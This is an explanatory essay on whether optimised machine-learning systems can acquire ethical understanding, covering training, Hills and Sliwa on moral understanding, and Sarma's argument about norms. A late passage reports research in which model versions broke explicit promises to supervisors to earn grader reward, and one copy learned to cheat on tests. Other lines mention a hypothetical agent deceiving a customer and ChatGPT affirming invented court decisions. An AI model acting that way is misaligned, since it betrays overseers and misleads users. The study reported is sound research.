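# Whether machine learning systems can acquire ethical understanding, and what would show it

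## The question, and how machine learning systems are trained

In machine learning, developers write a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until a program scores well on some measure, rather than writing out the program's behaviour by hand. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a system made this way can acquire ethical understanding, meaning whether it can grasp why acts are right or wrong well enough to judge new cases by the reasons that bear on them. (Most of them use "ethical" and "moral" interchangeably.) Some defend a structural claim, that systems made by optimisation cannot have such understanding, however good their design or training. Others defend an implementation claim, that any lack of understanding comes from particular data, objectives or designs, and that better ones could remedy it.

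In 2023 a man wrote to The Ethicist, the *New York Times* advice column of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. He had a trust fund that paid him $25,000 a month, but he had told his spouse, a doctor who worked long hours, that he was a consultant. After ten years of marriage, he wondered whether to confess. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, put the letter to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The model's answer favoured telling the truth, both because lies damage trust and because hiding the money had "denied your partner the opportunity to make fully informed decisions" about the couple's life together, including how hard to work. GPT-4 could not have copied Appiah's reply, because the column appeared after OpenAI had finished this version of the model.

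One reader may say that this answer shows understanding, because the system connected the secret to the doctor's working hours without anyone pointing out the link. Another may say that a system trained on many advice columns would write such a paragraph about any marital secret. This second reader may add that the answer ignores the man's statement that he repeatedly assured his spouse that they need not work. The first reader can reply that an assurance from someone who lies about the source of his income is a poor basis for a decision. They could argue for some time without the text settling the matter.

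Researchers are divided in much the same way. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that language models reason about morality "way better" than the average human. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of his university in Alabama, "You can perform well but not understand." Ratings of how useful the advice is do not settle the disagreement. In the journal version of the GPT-4 experiment, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) report that people who did not know the source of the advice found GPT-4's more useful than Appiah's in 57% of choices. One of the researchers told Knowledge at Wharton, their business school's magazine, that the study did not test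 whether AI has moral capabilities, and that in his opinion it has none.

### What optimisation does

A neural network, the kind of program behind language models, is a very long formula. Text goes in as numbers, the formula multiplies and adds, and other numbers come out. The formula's adjustable numbers are called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Before training, the parameters are random, so the output is random too.

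To train the network, developers choose a loss, a single number that is high when the output is bad by their chosen measure. They then compute the gradient, a list that gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step the other way:

$\theta_{new} = \theta_{old} - \eta \nabla L(\theta_{old})$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the step size. In a toy case with one parameter, the loss might be $L = (\theta - 3)^2$, which has gradient $2(\theta - 3)$. At $\theta = 0$ the gradient is −6, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the parameter moves to 0.6. The gradient there is −4.8, so the parameter moves to 1.08, and so on towards 3, where the loss is zero. Training a language model repeats this with billions of parameters at once, on a fresh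 batch of examples at each step.

Training is optimisation, which for this dispute means adjusting a system step by step to improve one number, the loss. Developers have to express whatever they want from the system in that number. The loss constrains only the formula's output, so two quite different arrangements of the parameters can have the same loss.

### From predicting text to following principles

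Language models are trained in several stages, each with its own objective. The longest is pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. The loss for each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose the text runs "trust is the foundation of any" and the next token is "relationship". If training raises the probability the model gives that token from 0.2 to 0.5, the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69.

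After pre-training, a model continues documents. If it is given the trust-fund letter, it might produce another letter. So developers usually train it next on questions paired with good answers, using the same loss. This step, called instruction tuning, teaches the model to reply.

The next stage is training on human preferences, which engineers call reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to these rankings. It takes a question and an answer and returns one number, the reward. A common loss for it is $-\ln \sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r_A$ is the reward for the preferred answer, $r_B$ is the reward for the other, and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. If the preferred answer gets 2 and the other gets 1, the predicted probability of this preference is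 73% and the loss is 0.31, and a wider gap would lower the loss further.

Once developers have a reward model, they can use it to train the language model by reinforcement learning. Sparks's *Machines and Moral Judgment* explains the terms of that field for philosophers. A policy is whatever selects an action in a given situation, and training changes the policy so that it collects more reward. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting far from the earlier model, because otherwise training tends to push the policy towards odd text that the reward model overrates. For mathematics and programming, a checking program can supply the reward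 instead, but no such program exists for the trust-fund letter.

The reward model predicts which answer people will prefer, which is not the same as predicting which answer is right. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare this to arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would call it mathematically competent because of those predictions.

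Some developers also train models on written principles. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developers write the principles in ordinary language. The model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own draft answers, and developers train it on the rewritten versions. The model also ranks pairs of answers by the principles, and its rankings replace some of the human ones. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (July 2026), the philosopher Lazar called Anthropic's first constitution "quite eclectic and a bit silly"; the company has since replaced it with a much longer document, which now underpins Claude's behaviour. Developers still turn the principles into examples and rankings, and gradient updates adjust the model's parameters to fit these, as in other training.

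### What is left when the system runs

Developers normally freeze a model's parameters once they release it. When someone types in the trust-fund letter, the computer runs the formula to get a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks the token that marks the end. It is running the policy that the objective shaped during training, but it no longer uses the objective itself, so it calculates no loss and runs no reward model.

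A traditional chess program, by contrast, uses its objective in every game. Before each move, it scores the positions it could reach and picks the move that leads to the best one. Some language-model products come closer to this by adding to the usual setup, for instance by generating several answers and having a reward model choose among them. A few systems add further learning during use.

Even if training rewarded human approval, the finished model may not aim at approval when it answers. It might respond to the facts that made people approve, such as the choices that the doctor never had, or to a tone that people like. Models of both kinds earn the same reward if they give the same answers on the training examples, so a high reward does not prove understanding. To find out which kind a model is, researchers have to test it on new cases where the two would answer differently, or look inside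 the network.

### Three strengths of the structural claim

People who say that machines of this kind do not understand ethics may mean claims of very different strength.

The boldest claim is that no optimised system can understand ethics, whatever its data, size or design. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, defends something close to this, arguing that optimisation puts all values on one scale and so cannot accommodate limits that must never be traded off. A claim this general has to rest on an argument, since nobody can survey every system that might be built. Refuting one of the argument's premises would remove that support, but proving the claim wrong would take an optimised system that does understand ethics. Good answers alone would not show that a system understands, because Sarma expects optimised systems to imitate moral behaviour very well. The two sides would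 first have to agree on what counts as understanding and how to test for it.

A more modest claim is that no system trained by present methods can understand ethics. Sparks comes close to this view, arguing that a reinforcement-learning agent with a fixed reward cannot assess whether pursuing that reward is right, and that a system trained to predict people's moral verdicts has a similar defect. But Sparks sees no reason to think machines capable of moral judgment are impossible, and finds agents that are uncertain about their own reward more promising. The claim about present methods would be refuted by a model that understood ethics after only the training stages described above, but not by one that needed a new method. Anyone who makes this claim also needs to give its date and list the methods it covers, because training on a long account of good character already differs considerably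 from training on rankings of paired answers.

The weakest claim, which May holds, is that no system understands ethics yet. He does not think current systems have moral competence, by which he means giving appropriate answers because of the morally relevant considerations, but he told UAB Reporter that "future AI systems might". One existing model that passed an adequate test would prove him wrong. His view is hardly structural, and someone who thinks better data or objectives would produce moral competence can accept it.

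The bold claim implies the modest one, and the modest one implies the weak one, provided that every existing system was trained with present methods. Evidence for a weaker claim does not carry over to a stronger one. If every current model failed every test, that would support May's claim but leave open whether different training would help. A single current model that understood ethics would refute all three claims.

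### From hand-written rules to language models

The question is older than language models. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) recounts that in 2006 the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of machine: those whose actions merely have ethical effects, those with ethical safeguards in their design, those that explicitly work out what is ethical, and full ethical agents with the consciousness and free will of adult humans. The field of machine ethics mostly tried to build the third kind. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) discussed two ways to do this. A top-down design starts from rules or an ethical theory, which programmers might write in formal logic or turn into a calculation of consequences. A bottom-up design learns from examples or experience, and hybrids combine the two. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes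 how MedEthEx, an early system for medical dilemmas, learned from a medical ethicist's judgements. She scored each option by how strongly it engaged four duties, such as respect for the patient's autonomy, and marked the right one. The program then searched for a rule that explained all her verdicts. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Later systems such as Delphi learned from many people's verdicts on everyday situations.

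MedEthEx received scores for the duties at stake in a case, so it never had to work out from a patient's story that autonomy was at stake. A human had already done that. A language model takes the story itself, in the person's own words, which is largely why the question of whether machines can acquire ethical understanding came back. Lazar, who once thought machine ethics as a technical field was mostly a waste of time, says the older systems were "light-years away" from the perception that even rudimentary moral skill needs. When he won funding for a project on AI and moral skill in 2019, AI systems performed so badly that aiming for even minimal moral competence seemed hopeless. Until about the middle of 2022, he would have called the idea fanciful.

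By July 2026 Lazar judged that current systems are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". He also suspects that there is "no fundamental obstacle" to making them competent across many cases together and in what they do, which directly contradicts the bold structural claim. This is the opinion of one specialist, whose laboratory works on this question and has received some funding from OpenAI, and May had said the opposite about current systems three months earlier. Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, which is recognising and understanding moral reasons, from practical competence, which is being disposed to act on them. His growing confidence concerns the analysis of single cases. His group has mostly studied analytical competence, and he calls the hope that this will help with conduct a bet that might prove wrong.

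## What ethical understanding is

A person can know that something is wrong without understanding why. Dishaw notes in *The Object of Moral Understanding* (2024) that most recent work treats moral understanding as understanding why some moral claim is true. The best-known account of this kind is Alison Hills's, set out in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and developed in *Understanding Why* (2016). In her view, understanding why an act is wrong means grasping the reasons that make it wrong, and this grasp is a set of abilities.

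### Hills's six abilities

Let p be a moral claim and q the reason why it is true. According to Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, someone who understands why p judges that p and that q is why. In the right circumstances, they can also do six things:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why p
2. explain why p in their own words
3. conclude that p, or that p is probable, on learning q
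4. conclude that p′, or that p′ is probable, on learning q′ (where p′ and q′ resemble p and q but are not the same)
5. give q as the right explanation, on learning p
6. give q′ as the right explanation, on learning p′

Hills thinks that understanding requires all six abilities to at least some extent. In 2009 she suspected that these six were also enough, but left open that understanding might require others.

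In the trust-fund letter, let p be the claim that the husband wronged the doctor by hiding his fund, and q the reason that the secret kept the doctor from making an informed decision about how hard to work. Suppose that Nadia, a friend of the couple, understands why p. She can follow GPT-4's explanation (1) and put it in her own words, perhaps by saying that the doctor gave up evenings for money they did not need (2). If she hears only about the hidden fund and what it kept the doctor from deciding, she concludes that the husband probably did wrong (3). If she hears only that he wronged the doctor by hiding the fund, she can say why it was wrong (5).

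To show the other two abilities, Nadia needs a similar case. Suppose a woman has learned that she is about to lose her job and says nothing to her husband, who is deciding whether to leave his own job and retrain. Nadia concludes from these facts that the silence is wrong (4). If somebody tells her that it is wrong and asks why, she answers that the husband is about to make his decision without knowing that his wife will lose her job (6).

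The similar cases matter most because they distinguish someone who grasps the reason from someone who has memorised a rule. Someone who had only learned "spouses should not keep secrets about money" would also condemn a man who hides a small lottery win for a week to buy his wife a birthday present. Nadia would not, because the money would not affect any decision his wife is making. Hills's own example is giving to charity, which is good because it helps people in great need. Someone who grasps this can also work out what follows when a charity is inefficient, or when there are other ways to help.

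Understanding, on Hills's account, is also factive. Nobody can understand why a moral claim is true if the claim is false or if they are wrong about the reason. A fluent explanation of a mistaken verdict therefore doesn't show understanding, and a tester who applies the account strictly has to decide which moral claims are true. That is easy in the trust fund case but hard for abortion. Lazar's group avoids this difficulty by starting from John Rawls's idea that citizens of a liberal democracy will disagree about deep moral questions, rather than assuming that dilemmas have objectively right answers.

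Hills also distinguishes having the abilities from exercising them. Nadia exercises her understanding only if she reaches her verdict through the reasons. She might have all six abilities and still copy her verdict from an advice column. A language model might produce a verdict through one learned habit and a suitable reason through another, and its answer would look the same as one reached through the reason.

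### The reliable friend

Much of the later debate uses an example from Hills's 2009 article. Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them further, she asks a friend she knows to be trustworthy and reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Suppose the friend is right. Eleanor then has moral knowledge because her source is reliable, whereas a coin toss that gave the same answer would have left her with only a true belief.

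In a fuller version, the friend, Mary, adds the reason: modern animal farming is cruel. Eleanor now knows why eating meat is wrong, but she cannot say what follows for fish or for animals reared in better conditions. She can repeat the reason but draw few conclusions from it, so in Hills's view she still does not understand why eating meat is wrong.

Hills also thinks that someone can understand why a moral claim is true without knowing why it is true. Suppose a textbook is full of errors but happens to be right that Pol Pot caused millions of deaths, and someone who reads this concludes that he was evil. The book is too unreliable to give the reader knowledge. Yet the reader has the right reason and can reason from it, so Hills says the reader understands why Pol Pot was evil.

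Pure moral testimony is philosophers' term for a statement that something is right or wrong, given without reasons. Most people would accept an economist's word that a 1% rise in sales tax will bring in a certain sum. If she adds that the rise would be morally wrong, Hills thinks they should ask why rather than check her credentials. Even if the economist is perfectly reliable, Hills thinks people who can make up their own minds about a moral question should do so, because only then do they respond to the reasons themselves. She allows exceptions for children, who need some moral beliefs to start from, and for adults who lack the necessary experience or weigh values badly.

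Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, sees no special problem with relying on moral testimony. She describes a couple planning a wedding who wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money. Their interest in the answer could bias them, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust and do as she says. This seems sensible, and thinking about it more themselves might only bring the bias back in. Sliwa argues that the problem in Eleanor's case is that the question is controversial. Another friend, just as reliable in general, would have told her the opposite. Someone who owns a possible Monet is in the same position when the experts disagree, and nobody concludes that testimony about art is suspect.

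Sliwa's diagnosis explains why Eleanor should be less sure about meat, but not why she doesn't know what to say when somebody asks about fish. She still wouldn't know if every expert agreed with her friend about meat.

### Sliwa's reply: understanding as knowledge

Sliwa (2017) took up that problem five years later in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, which argues that Eleanor simply knows less than Mary. Mary knows that farmers may keep animals in crowded and filthy stalls, feed them badly or take away their young, and she knows which of these happen. Eleanor knows only that the animals suffer in some way. On this view, understanding why an act is wrong means knowing enough about why it is wrong. How much is enough depends on the context, just as the standard for being empty is different for a drawer and a vacuum chamber.

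Part of Sliwa's case is linguistic. "I understand why Stalin was evil, and I don't know why Stalin was evil" sounds like a contradiction, which is odd if someone can have understanding without knowledge, as Hills says. Sliwa also cites survey studies by Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, who found no sign that people attribute understanding more readily than knowledge when someone is right by luck. Sliwa compares the lucky reader of a bad textbook to someone who looks at an apple-shaped box and believes there is an apple there. If the box happens to hold a real apple, the belief is true and came from working eyesight, but the person has not seen an apple.

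One objection is that more knowledge does not always bring understanding. The philosopher Stephen Grimm points out that a student can accept every step of a mathematical proof on a teacher's word and still not see how the theorem depends on the steps. Sliwa answers that a person can accept a sentence without learning what it says. If a doctor says that a friend died of lung cancer, specifically a small cell carcinoma, a listener with medical training can rule out other kinds of lung cancer, but a layperson who has never heard of those kinds learns only that it was lung cancer. Over weeks of conversation, though, Eleanor could learn enough from Mary to understand.

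This answer works, but it brings the two philosophers closer together than they sound. If knowledge includes seeing which possibilities a reason rules out, someone with enough knowledge will have most of the abilities Hills describes. Hills still thinks that being unable to answer the question about fish is part of lacking understanding, whereas Sliwa thinks it is an effect of not knowing enough. An examiner would ask Eleanor about fish on either view. The disagreement matters more for how a machine might acquire understanding, since a language model learns mostly from what people have written. If Sliwa is right, a learner able to take in what it is told can come to understand by being told enough. Hills thinks that trusting what one hears is not usually a way to acquire understanding.

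They differ more sharply over the general capacity for moral understanding, rather than the understanding of one particular thing. For Sliwa, this capacity is the ability to gain moral knowledge, by whatever route. Sliwa describes Julie, who is kind and honest and does the right thing in every situation she meets because she responds to what matters in it. When asked to explain, she shrugs and says that it is just the right thing to do. Julie lacks Hills's second ability and perhaps several others, yet it would be strange to say that she has no moral understanding. Sliwa also quotes George Orwell's account of a hanging in Burma. Orwell saw the condemned man step aside to avoid a puddle and, without reasoning his way to it, realised for the first time what it means to destroy a healthy, conscious man.

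Sliwa accepts that skill in giving moral explanations can be excellent evidence of understanding, although understanding does not consist in that skill. Among people it is usually good evidence, because most people who explain well have had to deal with what they are explaining. A language model can learn to explain from text alone, so its skill is weaker evidence. Julie's example also allows for a machine that judges well but explains badly, although there is little reason to expect training on text to produce one.

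### Noticing what matters

Hills's third and fourth abilities apply once a person has the reason, but in ordinary life somebody has to notice it first. Moral sensitivity is the ability to notice which features of a situation matter morally when nobody has pointed them out. MedEthEx, the early program for medical dilemmas, did not need this ability because a human identified those features for it.

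Sliwa gives the example of Julie, who has a great deal of ethical understanding. When a friend asks her how to deal with a quarrelsome relative at a family reunion, Julie asks who else will be there and how such quarrels usually go, rather than giving a verdict. The friend comes to see options they had not seen before. People can also reason well and have very little ethical understanding. Sliwa mentions philosophers who easily handle complex cases about fairness and equality but fail to notice gender inequality right in front of them.

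Sliwa's earlier article describes this kind of discernment as a skill learned through practice, like reading X-rays. A beginner sees white blotches, and must study many images before they can tell a sign of disease from a flaw in the picture. Someone who grew up with many siblings may likewise be quicker to spot unfairness, from practice. If this is right, a system could in principle learn this sensitivity from examples, provided the relevant features are present in them but not explicitly pointed out.

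Advice letters are a poor test of whether a model can notice which facts matter morally, because the writer has already chosen what to include. A fact such as a doctor's long hours is probably in the letter because it matters. Experimenters can make the test harder by mixing the relevant facts with many irrelevant ones. Lazar thinks current models, by all appearances, have the perceptual abilities that once seemed out of reach.

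### Acting for the right reasons

Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because cheating would be bad for business. He does the right thing, but nobody gives him moral credit for it. Even if profit always favoured honesty, it would still be an accident, as far as his motives go, that he treats his customers fairly.

Philosophers say that such an act lacks moral worth. Hills holds that an act has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. She imagines someone who consults a parish priest after a very ill friend asks for help to die. If the priest is reliable but says only that helping is acceptable, the person now knows what is right but cannot act for the reasons that make it right, because they don't know what those reasons are. Sliwa replies in a 2012 article that asking for advice in order to do the right thing can be morally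 worthy. If the later act falls short, the fault lies in the ignorance the person already had before the priest spoke.

The hard case is Huckleberry Finn. In chapter 16 of Mark Twain's novel, Huck has been helping Jim escape from slavery. He believes this is wrong because he was brought up to see it as stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He sets out to turn Jim in, but when he meets men hunting for runaway slaves, he cannot do it, and he tricks them into thinking the man on his raft is his father, ill with smallpox. Jonathan Bennett's essay *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* presents this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, in which sympathy wins.

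The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise. By her definition, quoted in lecture notes from MIT, a praiseworthy person does the right thing "in response to the features that make it right". Huck responds to such features in Jim, even though he cannot correctly represent them as moral reasons, according to the review of her book *Unprincipled Virtue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, requires the person both to care about doing what is right and to know that the act is right. Huck is convinced that he is doing wrong, so on this condition his lie has no moral worth, although one may still think he is not to blame for his bad upbringing. Some philosophers would give credit for either motive, but Arpaly argues in *Moral Worth* that this is inconsistent, because concern for rightness as such and concern for the features that make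 an act right cannot both give it moral worth.

Whether or not Huck deserves praise, he does not understand why helping Jim is right in Hills's sense, because he does not judge that it is right. So a system could respond to the right features without ethical understanding. It is also unclear which features Huck responds to. If he sees that Jim is a person with a claim to freedom, Arpaly's verdict seems fair. But if he merely likes Jim, he might have lied just as readily to protect a friend who had robbed someone. We can't tell which is true from this episode alone; we would need to know what Huck does for a runaway he dislikes. A model's honest advice is ambiguous in the same way, since honesty may have been rewarded in training, just as it was profitable for the shopkeeper.

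### Being moved by one's own judgement

Huck acts against his judgement, but a separate question is whether someone's moral judgement could fail to move them at all. Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is, other things being equal, moved to some degree to do it. Hills describes this view as widely held, and it leads to a well-known puzzle. On the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, a belief cannot move anyone to act without a separate desire. So if moral judgements do move people, they seem not to be beliefs. Hills is not persuaded by this argument. Sparks takes the puzzle as a sign that moral judgements resemble both beliefs and desires, and thinks this is part of what makes them hard to build into a machine.

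The standard challenge to internalism is the amoralist, an imagined person who agrees that hiding the trust fund was wrong and can explain why, but does not care. Externalists such as David Brink think the amoralist is possible, and that moral motivation is therefore separate from moral judgement. R. M. Hare replied that the amoralist uses "wrong" as if in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. Michael Smith compared the amoralist to someone blind from birth who uses a device to apply colour words correctly. People disagree about whether such a speaker has fully mastered the words, and the fact that the speaker never makes a mistake does not settle the question.

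Suppose a language model writes well about why deception is wrong, but deceives a customer to complete a task when it works as an agent. An externalist can say that the model understands ethics but lacks the motivation to act on it. Hare could say that the model uses "wrong" only to report what people call wrong. Smith defended a milder internalism, which holds that someone who judges an act to be right is either moved to do it or is irrational. So a depressed person could see what they should do and feel no motivation to do it, and perhaps a defective machine could too.

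Bad conduct is poor evidence that someone has no moral motivation. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told volunteers to give a screaming man electric shocks, which were fake, in steps from 15 to 450 volts. In the best-known version, most volunteers continued to 450 volts, many of them while protesting. The man's screams moved them, but not enough to make them stop. Internalism requires only some motivation, so a test of it would look for signs of that motivation, such as whether a system objects or gives up something to avoid the wrong act. Some philosophers would add that this motivation has to involve feeling, but Semler (2025) denies this in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*.

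### Analytical and practical competence

Julia Driver, writing on moral expertise, distinguishes people who are good at moral judgement or analysis from people who are good at moral practice. Lazar similarly distinguishes analytical from practical competence. The abilities Hills describes are analytical, as is moral sensitivity. Acting for the right reasons and being moved by one's judgement are practical, although an internalist would say that nobody can have full analytical competence without at least some practical competence.

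Lazar thinks that someone may know exactly what they should do and not want to do it, while someone else may reason badly about ethics but behave well by instinct. He remarks that people who want to become morally better do not usually think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the most direct way to do so.

This may explain part of the disagreement between Lazar and Joshua May about current systems. Lazar praises the systems' analysis. May requires that a system answer as it does because of the morally relevant considerations, which is closer to what Hills means by exercising one's understanding. A model could write out better reasoning than most people and still fail May's condition if something other than those considerations produced its answers. The table sets out what each notion would require.

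| Notion | A case that marks it off | What it would require of a machine |
|---|---|---|
| True moral belief | Eleanor, if she had tossed a coin | A correct verdict, however the machine reached it |
| Moral knowledge | Eleanor, after asking a reliable friend | A correct verdict from a reliable source or process |
| Understanding (Hills) | Nadia, who can carry the reason over to a new case | Following and giving explanations, and reasoning from reason to verdict and back, in this case and similar ones |
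| Understanding (Sliwa) | Julie, who judges well and cannot explain | The ability to gain moral knowledge from the facts of a case, with or without explanations |
| Moral sensitivity | Philosophers who reason well about equality and miss it close by | Picking out the relevant facts when nobody has marked them |
| Moral worth | Kant's shopkeeper lacks it; Huck is disputed | Doing the right thing because of what makes it right, including where reward or approval points elsewhere |
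| Being moved by one's judgement | The amoralist lacks it | Some disposition to act on its own verdicts, even at a cost |
| Practical competence | Someone who reasons badly and behaves well | Reliably doing what the reasons support when it acts, as well as when it gives advice |

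## The argument that an optimised system cannot be bound by norms

Sarma supports the bold structural claim with an argument about norms. In her terms, a rule is an explicit instruction, such as a ban on certain words, and programmers can build it into a system. A norm, such as the standard that people should not assert things without enough evidence, also covers situations that nobody foresaw. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American court case, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked the chatbot to verify the decisions, and it had told them they were real. Sarma thinks the lawyers treated the chatbot as a witness, who has a duty to tell the truth and can keep or break it. She compares it instead to a courtroom recording, which may be accurate but has no duties.

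Her argument has six steps:

1. A system is governed by norms only if it can hold some boundaries as categorical constraints, which it will not trade for any amount of other goods.
2. It must also be able to stop when something threatens such a boundary, even if carrying on would score higher.
3. Optimisation puts all values on one scale, so enough of one value can always outweigh another.
4. An optimised system always picks the option with the highest score, so it cannot stop in the required way.
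5. Language models trained on human preferences are optimised systems in the full sense.
6. So norms do not govern these models, or any other system that is optimised in the full sense.

Sarma uses "the full sense" to mean what she calls constitutive optimisation, in which maximising an objective determines every internal step and every output. Behavioural optimisation is weaker. For example, an executive can spend her career maximising her earnings and still be able to stop when the next step would be fraud. If she commits the fraud anyway, she has violated a norm, whereas Sarma thinks a language model that fails to stop could not have done otherwise.

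To illustrate the ability to stop, Sarma describes an aircraft whose instruments contradict each other in a storm. The autopilot keeps calculating a course from meaningless readings, while a human pilot feels alarm and stops. She argues that this alarm cannot be a form of reasoning. If it were, it would depend on the same faculty that may have failed, so it would need a monitor to check it, that monitor would need another, and so on.

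Sarma means the argument to apply to systems of any size and date. She writes that "You cannot scale your way out of argmax" (picking the highest-scoring option). Some people suggest that norm-following might emerge in large models as liquidity emerges from molecules. Sarma replies that liquidity does not contradict anything about molecules, but treating a boundary as absolute contradicts weighing it against everything else. She concludes that people should check every consequential output themselves and give the system no authority. In her view, a doctor working with a model bears all the responsibility, just as a doctor working with a microscope does.

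Even if the argument succeeds, it does not by itself show that an optimised system cannot have ethical understanding. None of Hills's six abilities is the ability to refrain from an act, and a system might explain correctly why a lie is wrong and then tell it for a reward. Sarma's conclusion is primarily about practical competence. It would extend to understanding only if, as motivational internalists think, nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being at all motivated to avoid it.

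### Categorical constraints and hard choices

Sarma writes that a system which gives up a boundary under enough pressure has no categorical boundaries, "only high-weighted preferences". By that standard, most people have no categorical boundary around promises, since they would break a promise to meet a friend if they had to drive an injured stranger to hospital. Sarma could answer that an agent needs only a few categorical constraints, perhaps against torture, but some moral philosophers reject even those. A consequentialist who believes that torturing one person would be right if it saved a million may be badly mistaken, but she is still trying to do what she thinks the reasons support, so it would be odd to class her with courtroom recordings.

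So categorical constraints are too strong a requirement for agency. It still matters whether optimised systems can have such constraints, because many ethical theories include some, and because people have good reason to want AI systems that would not help with a massacre, whatever the benefit.

Sarma calls holding such constraints "incommensurability", but the word usually means something else. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses the standard definition, on which two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. If the options were equally good, a slight improvement to one, such as letting the student contribute a little more to the war, would settle the choice. It does not, so they are not equal. A person who would never lie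 for money is in a different position, because she easily ranks honesty above any sum.

Hard choices do raise a problem for optimisation. A function that gives each option a single number must rank one of any two options higher or rank them equal, so it can't represent a choice like the student's. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. Some optimisers avoid a single number by listing every option that no other option beats on all counts. Wang points out that this doesn't help, because the list would include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, since each does better on something.

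Wang accepts that the argument does not apply directly to language models, which can generate text saying that a choice is hard. Part of the problem also comes from the training data. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, note that people who compare pairs of answers have to pick one, even when they find the two incomparable. If they see the same pair again, they may pick the other answer, and the system then models them as irrational. Letting them answer "neither" would change how the comparisons are collected.

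### Reward in training and the finished model

Sarma's argument requires that maximisation determine what a language model does when it runs. But a released model calculates probabilities for the next token, not a reward, and those probabilities do not measure how good the result would be.

A language model doesn't reliably produce its most probable answer either. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 as the first word of its answer and "No" a probability of 0.4. The most likely continuation has a probability of 0.3 after "Yes" and 0.9 after "No". A program that takes the most likely option at each step starts with "Yes" and produces an answer with a probability of 0.18, although an answer starting with "No" has a probability of 0.36. Most products also choose tokens partly at random. So Sarma's statement that the system always outputs the highest-scoring sequence is false of ordinary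 language models, whether the score is reward or probability.

A defender of the argument might say that training has made the model pursue reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this does not follow from training a model with reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those for recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because no press ever strengthened an interest in it. Training selects for reward, but it selects equally for anything that always accompanied reward, such as a clean floor. Turner's essay concerns policy-gradient methods, the kind of reinforcement learning that developers commonly use on language models.

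Sarma says much the same about people. Evolution selected their ancestors for reproductive success, but she denies that people therefore maximise it, because the mechanisms evolution produced work by their own logic. If that reasoning holds for people, she can't infer how a model works directly from how it was trained.

Some policies do pursue reward, however. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a long run of reinforcement learning without safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking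 it to complete a programming task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when taught that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The late version treats its promise much as Sarma would predict. But the earlier version was also optimised, and its beliefs about the grader affected its behaviour far less. Højmark and colleagues found a similar contrast in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. Its behaviour shifted by 33 percentage points towards whatever the grader was said to prefer, and by 86 points in a copy that had learned to cheat on tests. Reward-seeking therefore comes in degrees and depends on the training, as someone who holds the implementation claim would expect. It may also become more common. Since 2022, Turner has come to think it more likely,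 partly because language models have already learned about reward when reinforcement learning begins.

### Putting a constraint on one scale

Suppose a system does maximise a single number. Sarma says it must then trade away any boundary. In her example, accuracy adds 100 to the reward and user satisfaction adds 10, and the system gives up accuracy as soon as doing so brings 101 units of satisfaction.

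Philosophers call the alternative lexical priority, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Write $a$ for accuracy and $b$ for satisfaction. Accuracy has lexical priority if

$(a, b) \succ (a', b')$ whenever $a > a'$, or $a = a'$ and $b > b'$

where $\succ$ means "is better than". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no standard utility function can represent such an ordering. This seems to be just what Sarma needs.

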